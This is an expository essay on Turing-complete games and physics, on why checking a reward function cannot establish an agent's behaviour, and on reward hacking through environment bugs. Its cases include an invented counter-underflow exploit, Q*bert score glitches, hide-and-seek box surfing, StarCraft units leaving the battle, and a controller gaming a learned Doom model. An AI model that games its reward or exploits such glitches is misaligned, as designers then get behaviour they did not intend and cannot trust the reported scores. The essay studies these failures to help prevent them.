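*Turing Completeness and Sid Meier's Civilization* (de Wynter, 2021) describes a universal Turing machine in each of three games from Civilization, a series of strategy games about building an empire. The result is weaker than it looks because the player has to carry out the machine's rules. In Civilization: Beyond Earth, the tape is a strip of map tiles, each with no road, a road or a pillaged road. One worker unit moves along the tape, and a second records the machine's state by building special farms on nine other tiles. Each farm adds 3 to the empire's culture income, so an income of 7 with a base income of 1 means the machine is in state 2. The player reads the tile and the income, looks up the next step in a table and gives the workers their orders. De Wynter ran a small program this way, which halted after 11 instructions.

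The construction assumes an infinite map, an unlimited number of turns and a single player. The more serious difficulty is that nothing in the game's rules makes the player follow the table. The game supplies the memory, and the player, or a script that sends commands to the game, does the computing. Squared paper and a pencil would be Turing-complete in the same sense. This may still matter for training, since an agent could use such an environment as a notebook, but it differs from the *Magic* position, which computes without anyone's help.

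*Baba Is You*, a 2019 puzzle game, gives the clearest separation of language from dynamics. Its rules are words on blocks that the player can push. If the blocks spell BABA IS YOU, the player controls Baba, and replacing BABA with BANANA gives the player control of the banana instead. Geller (2022) points out that the game as sold is decidable, and so not Turing-complete, even though the player can rewrite its rules. Levels are finite, there are finitely many kinds of object, and a tile can hold at most six copies of an object. The number of states is therefore finite, and an algorithm can try every move from every state it reaches.

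Geller then adds a hallway, two tiles high and endlessly long, to one side of the level. With this one change, no algorithm can decide which levels the player can win. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which starts from a few pairs of binary strings. The task is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first strings joined together equal the second strings joined together. Here is one instance:

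| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | 1 | 0 | 010 | 11 | 010 |
| Second string | 10 | 10 | 01 | 1 | 10 |

The sequence 1, 2, 1, 3, 3, 4 is a solution, since both rows then read 10101001011. No algorithm can determine for every set of five pairs whether a solution exists, because there is no limit on how long the shortest solution might be.

In the modified level, the player has five buttons, one for each pair. Each button sends copies of its pair's strings into the hallway as two rows of lava and ice blocks. The top row uses lava for 1 and ice for 0, and the bottom row uses the reverse. The player can then push the rows together. Lava and ice destroy each other, so a column disappears if its two digits match, and the player wins if nothing is left. The player can therefore win exactly when the strings have a solution.

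The game is decidable if the hallway is a million tiles long and undecidable if it is endless, even though both versions have the same programming language, rules and artwork. Geller also notes that players had already built Conway's Game of Life inside *Baba Is You*, but had not connected it to winning or losing. An environment can be capable of any computation even when it is easy to determine whether players can win.

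### Balls and fluids

A robot acts in the physical world, which has no programming language, so the claim that physics is Turing-complete can only be about its dynamics. Physics needs a more careful definition than games do, because a position in space is a real number, whose infinitely many digits can hide information.

Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, give a precise version. A configuration s of a Turing machine consists of the tape's contents, the machine's internal state and the position of its head. Let Δ(s) be the configuration one step later. Now take a physical system with a space X of possible states and a map F that moves it forward by one step. The system simulates the machine if there is a continuous encoding Φ, which assigns a point of X to each configuration, such that

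F(Φ(s)) = Φ(Δ(s)) for every s.

In other words, encoding a configuration and letting the physics run gives the same point as running the machine for one step and then encoding the result. In a continuous system, such as a rolling ball, machine steps may take different lengths of time, as long as an algorithm can compute each length. The system is Turing-complete if it simulates a universal machine in this way. No algorithm can then decide, for every starting point, whether the system will ever enter the region that corresponds to halting.

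The definition also requires an algorithm that outputs the exact coordinates of Φ(s) in finite time. Miranda and Ramos explain why with an example of cheating. Suppose a builder knew in advance which inputs make a machine halt, and placed the walls of a billiard table so that those inputs sent the ball left and all others sent it right. Predicting the ball's direction would be as hard as the halting problem, but the ball would have computed nothing, because the answers would already be in the walls. The builder could instead cheat in the encoding, by choosing a starting point whose digits list the machine's entire future. The motion would then only reveal those digits one by one. To count as Turing-complete, a system must produce the undecidability through its own motion, starting from a description that someone could write down.

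They do not apply this test to games, but it is useful there too. The *Magic* position easily passes, because the cards carry out the whole computation. *Civilization* may not pass, because the machine's instructions come from the player rather than the game.

Pinball shows how a moving object can hold an unlimited amount of data. *How Pinball Wizards Simulate a Turing Machine* (Adejoh, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) builds a machine with two stacks of binary digits. Questions such as halting are decidable for machines with one stack, such as pushdown reward machines, but a machine with two stacks is as powerful as a Turing machine. The first stack is the ball's distance from the left end of a certain line when it crosses that line, and the second is how late it arrives. A stack that reads 01 from the top is the binary fraction 0.01, or 1/4. To push a 1, the table adds 1 and halves the result,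 which gives 5/8, or 0.101 in binary. To pop that digit, it doubles the number to get 1.25. Because this is at least 1, the digit was a 1, and subtracting it leaves the original stack, 0.25.

Pairs of curved walls halve or double the ball's position, and bumpers that speed the ball up and then slow it down again halve or double its lateness. The ball is a single point, it never loses energy by accident, and all positions and times are exact. Adejoh and colleagues leave open how friction, a ball with some width or small random disturbances would change the result, and whether moving parts are necessary in two dimensions.

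Miranda and Ramos answered that question two months later. Their table has fixed walls and one ball, which moves at constant speed. They encode the tape as a number between 0 and 1, written in base 3 with the digit 2 for each 1 on the tape. They then scale this number into a smaller interval that depends on the position of the machine's head. When the head moves, parabolic walls move the ball from one interval to the next. The machine reads a symbol when the ball bounces off a wall made of many short sloping segments, which send it left for 0 and right for 1. Corridors then lead the ball to the walls for the next instruction. For such tables, it is undecidable whether a given path will enter a given region, and whether it will ever repeat.

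The table is finite in size, but its reading walls need infinitely many ever finer segments. When the head is at cell k, the wall needs 2²ᵏ segments for each symbol, each covering a width of 3^−(3k+2). At cell 10 that is about a million segments per symbol. If the interval is a metre wide, each of these segments covers about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton, so nobody can build the table for a tape of even a dozen cells, let alone an endless one.

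Fluids need a different kind of idealisation. In *Constructing Turing Complete Euler Flows in Dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) constructed a steady flow in which the path of a single drifting particle simulates a universal Turing machine. The fluid fills a three-dimensional sphere, which is like the surface of a ball but with one more dimension, and part of that sphere has a specially designed measure of distance. The particle repeatedly crosses a disc inside the fluid. Each crossing point encodes the machine's configuration, and each return to the disc carries out one step.

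The fluid must have no viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey pour slowly. Cardona and colleagues calculated that if this particular flow has viscosity ν, its speed decays as e^(−νt). Over all future time, a particle then travels only as far as it would have gone in M/ν units of time without viscosity, where M is the initial strength of the flow. With M = 1 and ν = 0.01, that is 100 units, so the machine completes only a finite number of steps. This limit may not apply to every viscous flow. Miranda and Ramos cite a 2026 paper on Turing-complete steady flows under the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity.

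### Finite memory

Each of these proofs needs unlimited enemies, map tiles, table space, or digits in a position, which no real environment provides. The results about physics also don't carry over to simulators, because a physics engine typically stores a position as a 64-bit number with 53 significant binary digits. In a simulated pinball machine, rounding would start to destroy the bottom of the stack after about fifty pushes. de Wynter concedes that Civilization on real hardware is equivalent to a machine with a tape of limited length.

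This objection is correct. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible memory states, so if it runs without outside input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. The halting problem for such a machine can therefore be decided by running it until it stops or repeats a state. If an agent supplies inputs, an algorithm can try every action from the starting state and from each new state it finds, as in the check of the key-and-exit machine, until it has found every state the agent can reach. So every question about which states an agent can reach in a real simulator is decidable in principle.

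We can also infer little about any one level from a theorem about all levels. Demaine and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible Mario level, whether it can be finished, but a ten-year-old can see how to finish most of the levels Nintendo sells.

The difficulty is the size of the search. The Atari 2600 is a games console from 1977, and researchers have trained a great many reinforcement learning agents on its games. It has 128 bytes of working memory. That is 1,024 bits, so there are

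2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸

possible memory states, before counting the few extra bits in the processor and video chip. A computer that examined a billion billion states every second would need about 10²⁹⁰ seconds to go through them, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Any given game will reach only a tiny fraction of these states, but there is no general way to find out which ones without exploring them. And 128 bytes is very little. For a software workspace with one gigabyte of memory, the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits.

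A step limit made the checks on rewards with counters workable, but it helps much less here. An Atari agent can choose from up to 18 joystick actions at each step, so there are up to about 10¹²⁵⁵ possible sequences of 1,000 steps. Many lead to the same state, but a checker can't skip any of them until it has identified which ones do.

Finite memory therefore makes the problem solvable in principle but hopeless in practice, at least for a method that has to work on every environment. Better general methods may exist, but there are reasons to doubt that they would help much. Without a memory limit, the time hierarchy theorem implies that no single method can predict the first t steps of every program in much less than t steps. For programs with a fixed amount of memory, nobody has found a fast general method or proved that none exists. The same applies to ordinary software. A laptop has finite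 memory, so the halting problem for its programs is decidable, but this is no practical help in debugging them.

When someone calls a real simulator Turing-complete, they can fairly be taken to mean that its dynamics can run arbitrary programs up to the limit of its memory, and that nobody knows a general shortcut that is faster than running it. Particular systems and questions can still have shortcuts. A simulated pendulum's dynamics are so simple that a formula gives its position at any time, even if the simulator is a large C++ program. On a billiard table designed by Miranda and Ramos, no algorithm can always tell whether the ball will reach a given region, but one line of algebra proves that its speed never changes.

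## Why checking the reward leaves behaviour unchecked

The table for the key-and-exit machine covers every trace that could earn a reward. An agent in training produces only traces that its environment allows, and training favours whichever of those pay best. The table does not tell the designers which ones these are. The argument that no check on the reward can tell them has four steps:

1. What an agent earns reward for depends on which label traces it can reach.
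2. Which label traces it can reach is a fact about the environment and its labelling function.
3. If the environment can be any program, no algorithm can always work out what is reachable.
4. So no check on the reward alone can establish what the best-paid behaviour is.

Researchers have established parts of this argument separately, but no single work seems to combine them. The conclusion as worded follows from the first two steps, because a checker that reads only the reward machine has no information about the map or the physics. Undecidability matters because it rules out the obvious fix of having the checker read the environment's code as well.

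### What the reward contributes and what the environment contributes

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected total reward of a policy π as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F^π(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. F^π(s, a) is the visit count, the number of times the policy can expect to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. A reward machine fits this formula if s includes the machine's current state as well as the environment's.

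The designers write R, but the visit counts F depend only on the policy and the environment, so checking R gives no information about F. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) makes the same separation for label traces. It removes the reward from the description of an environment, attaches labels to the states, and defines the set of label sequences that the resulting labelled environment can produce.

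*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from 2016, in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. The score includes points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire, for a score about 20% above the human average. Dharna and colleagues think it would probably not have learned this if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. A rule that gives points for each target would have been the same in either case. They conclude that "one cannot just analyze the reward function alone".

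The exception is a reward that depends only on the agent's own actions, though few useful tasks have one. If the agent gets one point for every left turn, for example, the best policy is to turn left forever, whatever the environment does.

### A wall that opens when a program halts

A short construction shows that no checker, even one that reads the environment's code along with the reward machine, can correctly report for every environment whether the machine can ever give a reward there.

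For any program M that needs no input, we can build a grid with a key in it and a wall all the way round the exit. Each time the robot acts, the grid's update code also advances M by one instruction. If M ever halts, the code removes one block of the wall, which opens a shortcut to the exit. The reward is still the three-state key-and-exit machine.

If M halts, the robot can pick up the key, wait for the gap to appear, walk through it and collect its point. If M never halts, the wall stays closed, d is never true and the machine never awards a point. Anyone who had the checker could therefore find out whether any program halts by mechanically writing the corresponding grid and checking whether the machine can award a point in it. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist.

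Which behaviour earns the most reward is undecidable for the same reason. Standing still forever is as good as anything else if M never halts, but worse than waiting for the gap if it does. A safety team might also ask whether the robot can earn the point without ever touching the key. If we change the environment so that the exit is open and the code adds one to the robot's key counter when M halts, the answer depends on whether M halts.

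The reward machine is the same for every M, so a simpler reward language would not help. Even a memoryless reward that gives one point for reaching the exit leads to the same result.

Chance makes the problem harder still. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives the example of deciding whether a program that draws random numbers will stop with probability 1. Although no agent is making choices, this problem is "highly undecidable", meaning that even a device that could solve the halting problem could not solve it.

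### Step limits and particular programs

The construction needs an M with unlimited memory and a robot that can wait indefinitely. Real training episodes have a step limit, which makes the question decidable. In the walled grid, the question is also easy to answer because nothing the robot does affects M. A checker can run M for as many steps as an episode allows and see whether the wall opens.

Most environments are less convenient, because the agent's actions change what happens next. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which tested agents on Atari games, ended each episode after at most five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that agents commonly choose a new action only every fourth or fifth frame. Choosing on every fourth frame gives 4,500 decisions, so the number of possible action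 sequences, already about 10¹²⁵⁵ for 1,000 steps, rises to

18⁴⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁵⁶⁴⁹

possible sequences. So the step limit turns an impossible problem into an impractical one, unless somebody understands the particular game well enough to rule out most of the sequences at once.

People can sometimes prove how a particular program will behave, even though the question is undecidable for programs in general. Melo, Máximo and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model meets a given non-trivial standard for its outputs. But some models provably meet the standard because their builders assembled them from operations already proved to meet it. Melo and colleagues conclude that the guarantee should come from how a system is built, since nobody can count on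 establishing it afterwards for an arbitrary system. The same conclusion applies to environments.

A program can also be small enough to search exhaustively. An ordinary version of the key-and-exit grid has 100 cells for the robot, at most 256 values for a one-byte key counter, and 101 possible locations for the key, which is either in a cell or with the robot. Including the three states of the reward machine, that makes at most about 7.8 million combinations, which a laptop can search quickly. But the search has to run the grid's code, which the check on the reward did not examine.

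### Ten steps to the exit

No hidden program is needed to defeat the key-and-exit reward. An ordinary bug is enough.

The robot starts at cell (0, 0), with the key at (9, 0) and the exit at (0, 9). It can move in four directions, pick up and drop. The grid stores the robot's key count in an unsigned byte, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Label k is true when the count is above zero. The code for "drop" subtracts one from the count without first testing for zero. If the robot drops when it is holding nothing, the count wraps round to 255 and k becomes true.

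The honest route takes 28 steps: nine to reach the key, one to pick it up and eighteen to reach the exit. The exploit takes ten: one to drop a key the robot does not have and nine to reach the exit. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the point is worth 0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.755 by the honest route and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 by the exploit, so a training method that works well will teach the robot the exploit. (The usual formula leaves the first step undiscounted, which raises both figures by about 1%.)

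The theorem that k comes before the rewarded d is still true. The exploit produces a trace with k alone for nine steps and then k and d together, which the table allows. It also passes the stricter check that the robot still has the key when it collects the point, because the counter is still at 255. Both proofs are about k, which no longer depends on whether the robot has the key.

A more powerful reward language would not have caught this either. In a correct grid with the key at (0, 0), under the robot, the robot would pick it up at the first step, walk nine cells to the exit, and produce exactly the same label trace. So no reward function that reads only these labels can reward this robot but not the earlier one, even if written in unrestricted Python. The designers could require k to stay false until the tenth step, but they would need to know where the key is to write that rule.

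In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe exploits of simulator bugs as "a failure of abstraction". The designers of the grid thought in terms of keys, but the program contained only a byte, which didn't match their idea of a key in a case nobody had considered. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same can happen outside simulators. For example, the designers of a traffic-routing system might implicitly assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

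Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the remedy is generally to change what the agent earns reward for. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a glitch or an omission, and the remedy is usually to change the environment. The grid clearly belongs in the second category. Adding one line that tests for zero removes the exploit without changing the reward machine.

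### Finding an exploit and ruling one out

An agent can find an exploit even if an algorithm cannot always determine whether one exists. The agent only has to stumble on one sequence of actions that earns reward, without proving anything about the environment, and training will then make that sequence more frequent.

In the grid, the robot would find the exploit almost at once during training. If it picks among its six actions at random, it will choose "drop" at least once in its first 20 steps about 97% of the time. From then on k is true, and making k false again would take 255 more drops, so the robot only has to reach the exit. To earn the point as intended, it has to reach one particular cell out of a hundred, choose "pick up" there, and then reach the exit. Even without discounting, when both routes are worth one point, the robot would probably find the exploit first.

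The same imbalance exists at a larger scale. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, agents chose an action on every fifth frame and trained for 5,000 episodes, which comes to at most 18 million decisions. These covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, but they were enough for agents to learn which actions score. Machado and colleagues point out that the original Atari emulator had no randomness. Every game started in the same state, so an agent could score highly by memorising one good sequence of actions, and an exploit that worked once would work every time. They recommend adding some randomness, which makes a memorised sequence less reliable but doesn't remove a bug that, like the one in the grid, still works when the actions vary slightly.

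*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents with reinforcement learning, describes how developers audited the training environments before the run but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks, so the figure is not a count of exploits, but it suggests that a careful inspection can miss many problems before agents start training in an environment.

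The fault can also be deliberate. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that altering a simulator's dynamics can corrupt an agent's training without changing its rewards.

### When a proof about the reward does cover behaviour

A proof about the reward is still useful, because it becomes a proof about behaviour under two conditions. The first is that the labels k and d are sound, meaning that in every state the agent can reach, each label is true only when the fact it stands for is true. The second is that the designers would accept any episode in which the robot had the key and later reached the exit. The table proves that every rewarded trace has k before d. If the labels are sound, the robot had the key and then reached the exit in every rewarded episode, so every such episode is acceptable, however large and complicated the environment's program is.

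The proof uses soundness in only one direction. If the sensor sometimes fails to detect the key, the robot doesn't get a point it deserved, but the guarantee still holds. If the reward instead required the robot not to have broken a decoration, a missed detection would let a bad episode earn the point.

The underflow bug violates soundness. Other exploits leave the labels sound but violate the second condition. When the simulated body slid along horizontally, a label for "has moved forward" would have been accurate, but the designers wanted it to walk. Likewise, a robot that slips through a wall on its way to the key does have the key afterwards. Whether slipping through the wall matters depends on why the designers put it there.

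Soundness is a claim about reachable states, so no algorithm can verify it for every environment. The grid that adds a key when M halts is a counterexample to any proposed method. But soundness is a much narrower claim than one about everything the agent might do, and it may be easy to prove for a given program. In the grid, it is enough to show that the counter always equals the number of keys the robot holds. Both start at zero, and only two pieces of code change the counter, so the two numbers stay equal if each piece keeps them equal. The code for "pick up" does this, but the code for "drop" fails to when the counter is at zero. A reader who checked both pieces for this would find the bug without working out any routes.

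This reasoning assumes that no other part of the program can write to that byte. In a language such as C, a mistake in one part of a program can overwrite another part's memory, so the assumption needs a separate proof.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only episodes that earn the reward, so a robot that fails to reach the exit may have done anything during the episode.

### Simplified rewards

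The second condition is harder to meet when the reward language is weaker. If the language cannot express something the designers care about, they have to leave it out and hope that the simpler reward still leads to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues studied when this hope is justified. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the score on one function while lowering it on the other.

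Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A reward that covers only the attic and the bedroom does no harm, because any set of rooms that earns more reward than another is worth at least as much to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the opposite.

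Ignoring differences in value is also safe only in some cases. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, a reward of one point for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5 points to the owner) above the kitchen alone. Both simplifications seem natural, and checking the simplified reward on its own would not reveal the problem.

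If the agent can follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random, then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a direction in that space, with policies further along the direction earning more. If two directions differ and there is room to move every way from some point, some small step will increase one reward and decrease the other, so the pair is hackable.

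Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is strict. It counts any disagreement between the two rewards, including disagreements over policies that no training run would find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not happen to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also assume that every state is reachable, whereas the key-and-exit example depended on which states could be reached.

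*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) swaps the roles in the same definition, holding the reward fixed and comparing two environments. The two are exploitable if some policy is better than another in the first environment but worse in the second. The grid the designers intended and the grid they coded meet this definition. Fetching the key is worth 0.755 in both grids, but the trick with "drop" is worth nothing in the intended grid and 0.904 in the coded one.

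As with rewards, if the agent can follow any policy, two environments must either rank all policies identically or rank some pair in opposite orders, unless every policy earns the same reward in one of them. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always a different, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the true one, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line (a condition the 2026 paper adds to the original theorem). There is no such guarantee for environments.

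The paper does give a bound on how large the disagreements can be. Let δ be the largest difference between the two environments' transition probabilities, taken over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither environment can prefer its favourite by more than ε while the other prefers the opposite by more than ε, as long as

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

With γ = 0.99 the left side is 100. The two grids disagree by about 0.15, and to rule out a disagreement that large in advance, δ would have to be below about 0.000015. It is actually 1, the largest possible value, because "drop" with no key in hand always leads to different states in the two grids. The coded grid handles every move and pick-up correctly, but the bound depends on the worst case, so one mishandled action makes it useless.

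## Glitches in games and physics engines that agents have exploited

The grid whose key counter wraps round to 255 is invented, but agents have found comparable faults in commercial games, physics engines and neural-network simulators. Dharna and colleagues (2026) retell the CoastRunners story in a collection of 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour, 16 of which the scientists involved recounted for the first time. People pass on the stories that surprised them, so such a collection can show what is possible but not how common it is. Several accounts record the reward and what the researchers changed afterwards, which is enough to test whether a better reward would have helped. As in the grid, that depends on whether the exploit's label trace differs from the traces of the play the designers wanted.

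### Q*bert's blinking platforms

Q*bert is an arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and finishes a level by changing the colour of all of them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play the Atari version with an evolution strategy, using the game's score as the reward. Each round, the method makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters, plays one game with each, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

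Three networks trained on Q*bert were each tested over 30 games. Two of them averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, while the third averaged 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The third network scored low in 22 of its games, so it must have averaged nearly a million points in the other eight.

In the high-scoring games, the agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. Instead of the game advancing to the second level, the platforms began to blink and the score rose rapidly until the episode reached its time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they do not know why this happens. The 30 games differed only in a random wait of up to 30 steps at the start, so the trick evidently depends on conditions that the network could not always reproduce.

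If the agent had earned a point for each completed level, the bug would have been worthless even if the designers didn't know about it, because the game never got to the second level. The designers could also have kept the score but capped the points available in each level. An algorithm could have proved that cap, just as the table for the key-and-exit machine proved that no trace earns more than 1 point. Both remedies need a "level completed" label that stays correct while the game is malfunctioning, and nobody can guarantee that without knowing the cause of the malfunction.

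Rewarding only completed levels also has a drawback, since an agent that rarely finishes a level has little to learn from. Dharna and colleagues note that winning the dungeon game NetHack is so rare that rewarding only wins gives no usable signal. In NetHack too, researchers commonly use the score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a second trick in Q*bert that involves no bug. The agent waits until an enemy is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the points for the enemy are enough to earn a new one, so it repeats the cycle. The game's rules work as its programmers presumably intended, and the fault is in using the score as the reward. Rewarding completed levels instead would have stopped this trick too.

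Nobody blocked either trick, because the researchers wanted high scores and listed both discoveries among their paper's contributions. Whether the blinking platforms count as an environment exploit depends on what the experimenters wanted.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls in the MuJoCo physics engine. The first 96 of the 240 steps in each episode gave no reward, so that the hiders could prepare while the seekers stood still. At each later step, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Apart from a penalty described below, one could write this reward as a reward machine with a single working state and two labels, one for whether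 any hider is visible and one for whether the preparation is over, and any check on that machine would be quick.

In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the floor had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and always won. To stop this, the researchers put walls around the playing area and took 10 points from any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies at every step, a hider that is out of sight but out of bounds loses a net 9 points a step, compared with 1 point for being seen in bounds.

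A change to the reward was at least part of the fix here. The reward needed a new label for being out of bounds, because a hider who runs away forever is as hidden as one behind a barricade. The walls may have helped more than this change did. When Baker and colleagues later removed walls from games with one agent on each side, hiders in some of the training runs went back to running away, using boxes as moving shields, even though the published reward includes the penalty for going out of bounds.

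The later exploits came after very long training. Hiders learned to build forts after about 25 million episodes. Seekers needed another 75 million to learn to climb in over ramps, and 10 million episodes after that, hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million episodes in total, seekers began moving boxes next to the locked ramps, climbing on top, and riding the boxes across the floor to the fort.

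A real person standing on a box cannot drag it by pulling on it, because the pull on the box and the reaction on the person cancel out. They have to push against something else, such as the ground. In this environment, the "move" action applies a horizontal force to the agent without checking whether the agent is touching the ground, and the "grab" action binds the agent to the nearest object. An agent that stands on a box, grabs it and moves therefore takes the box with it.

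The labels were accurate even when a seeker rode a box up to a fort and looked in, because the hiders really were visible. A seeker who climbs a ramp and a seeker who surfs on a box can produce the same label trace, in which the hiders are out of sight for a while and then in view. A reward based only on visibility therefore cannot favor one over the other. The designers could have added a label for "holding a box while standing on it" and penalized it, but only if they had thought of surfing. In that case, they could instead have made the force depend on contact with the ground.

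Baker and colleagues do not report either repair. The hiders learned to defend themselves by locking every box before building the fort, though teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers count surfing as one of six stages of increasingly clever strategy, and near the end of the paper they list it among "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should exclude.

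Hiders also learned to push ramps into a corner of the playing area at an angle that forced them through the wall, where no seeker could reach them. MuJoCo treats contact between objects as a soft constraint and takes several time steps to push overlapping objects apart, which may be why the ramps went through. The visibility labels again stayed correct. A penalty based only on where the ramp ends up could have covered this case without anyone foreseeing the trick. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues did penalise agents for taking objects outside the area.

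In one of their variants, a penalty aimed at the wrong behavior delayed an exploit but did not prevent it. Seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost the same number. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. The seekers could not move during the preparation phase, but the hiders could move them, so the hiders pushed them into a corner and boxed them in. The rules already penalized hiders for going too close to the outer walls after that phase, and under those rules the strategy appeared after 70 billion steps of experience. It appeared after 35 billion steps without the penalty and after 140 billion when the penalty applied throughout the episode. In that last version, hiders learned to stay away from the walls and push the seekers with a long box. Making the seekers immovable during the preparation phase would presumably have prevented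 the exploit.

OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in its account of the project that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

### StarCraft units that left the battle

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Most applications of reinforcement learning to this game use one agent to command an army. The challenge instead gave each soldier its own learning agent, which could observe only the soldier's surroundings, so that the agents would have to learn to cooperate. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy.

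Agents found ways to exploit both of the available rewards. The default reward gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for winning. The sparse reward gives 1 point for a win and subtracts 1 for a loss.

Some enemy units have shields that recover over time, and agents were rewarded for damaging those shields. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to avoid killing these units, let the shields recover and then shoot at them again. The reward clearly caused this, and the sparse reward removes the incentive because damage earns nothing.

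Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, described the first experiments without the extra points. The reward rose during training, which the researchers took as a sign that their agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area in which the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over the units and fought the battle for them, quite competently, though Foerster gives no win rates.

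The sparse reward's definition of winning is hard to improve on. The battles were real victories under the game's rules, and a battle has the same outcome whether the built-in program or the agents win it. The designers also wanted the agents to do the fighting, but neither reward contained a label for that. They could not have found the omission by checking the reward, because nothing in it suggests that control can pass from the agents to the built-in program.

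The team fixed the environment by changing what happens at the boundary so that the built-in program no longer intervenes. Idle units in StarCraft II normally return fire without orders. According to the team's paper, the designers also disabled this behavior for the agents' side so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves.

A penalty for leaving the area would probably have worked as well. In a reward machine, it would be a transition to a terminal state with no reward, like the one for breaking a decoration in the coffee task. But a penalty makes the edge dangerous, which might discourage useful tactics, whereas the changed boundary lets units approach the edge without consequences. In one of the battles, three units can beat five opponents only by leading them around the map for at least 100 steps, which takes space.

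### Environments made of neural networks

In all of these games, a programmer could open the code and look for the faulty rule. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent in an environment that had no written rules. They started from a scenario in the shooting game Doom where monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

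The researchers first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in Doom. One neural network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers. A second network learned to predict the next list, and whether the player would die, from the current list, the player's action and its own memory of earlier steps. The second network then replaced the game during training. The researchers trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely on these predictions, then tested it in the real game.

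In Ha and Schmidhuber's initial experiments, a controller trained inside a neural network's imitation of Doom found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. This is not possible in Doom itself. The network had only learned to imitate the game in situations that came up in random play, and some sequences of movements led it into states where its predictions were wrong. The controller also received the network's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to all the internal states of the game engine.

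They fixed this by making the environment less predictable. The second network outputs a range of possible next steps, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks from it. At higher temperatures, fireballs move more erratically, so a trick that depends on precise predictions fails more often. The scores below are averages in time steps. A player that moves at random survives about 210 steps in the real game.

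| Temperature | Score in the learned environment | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

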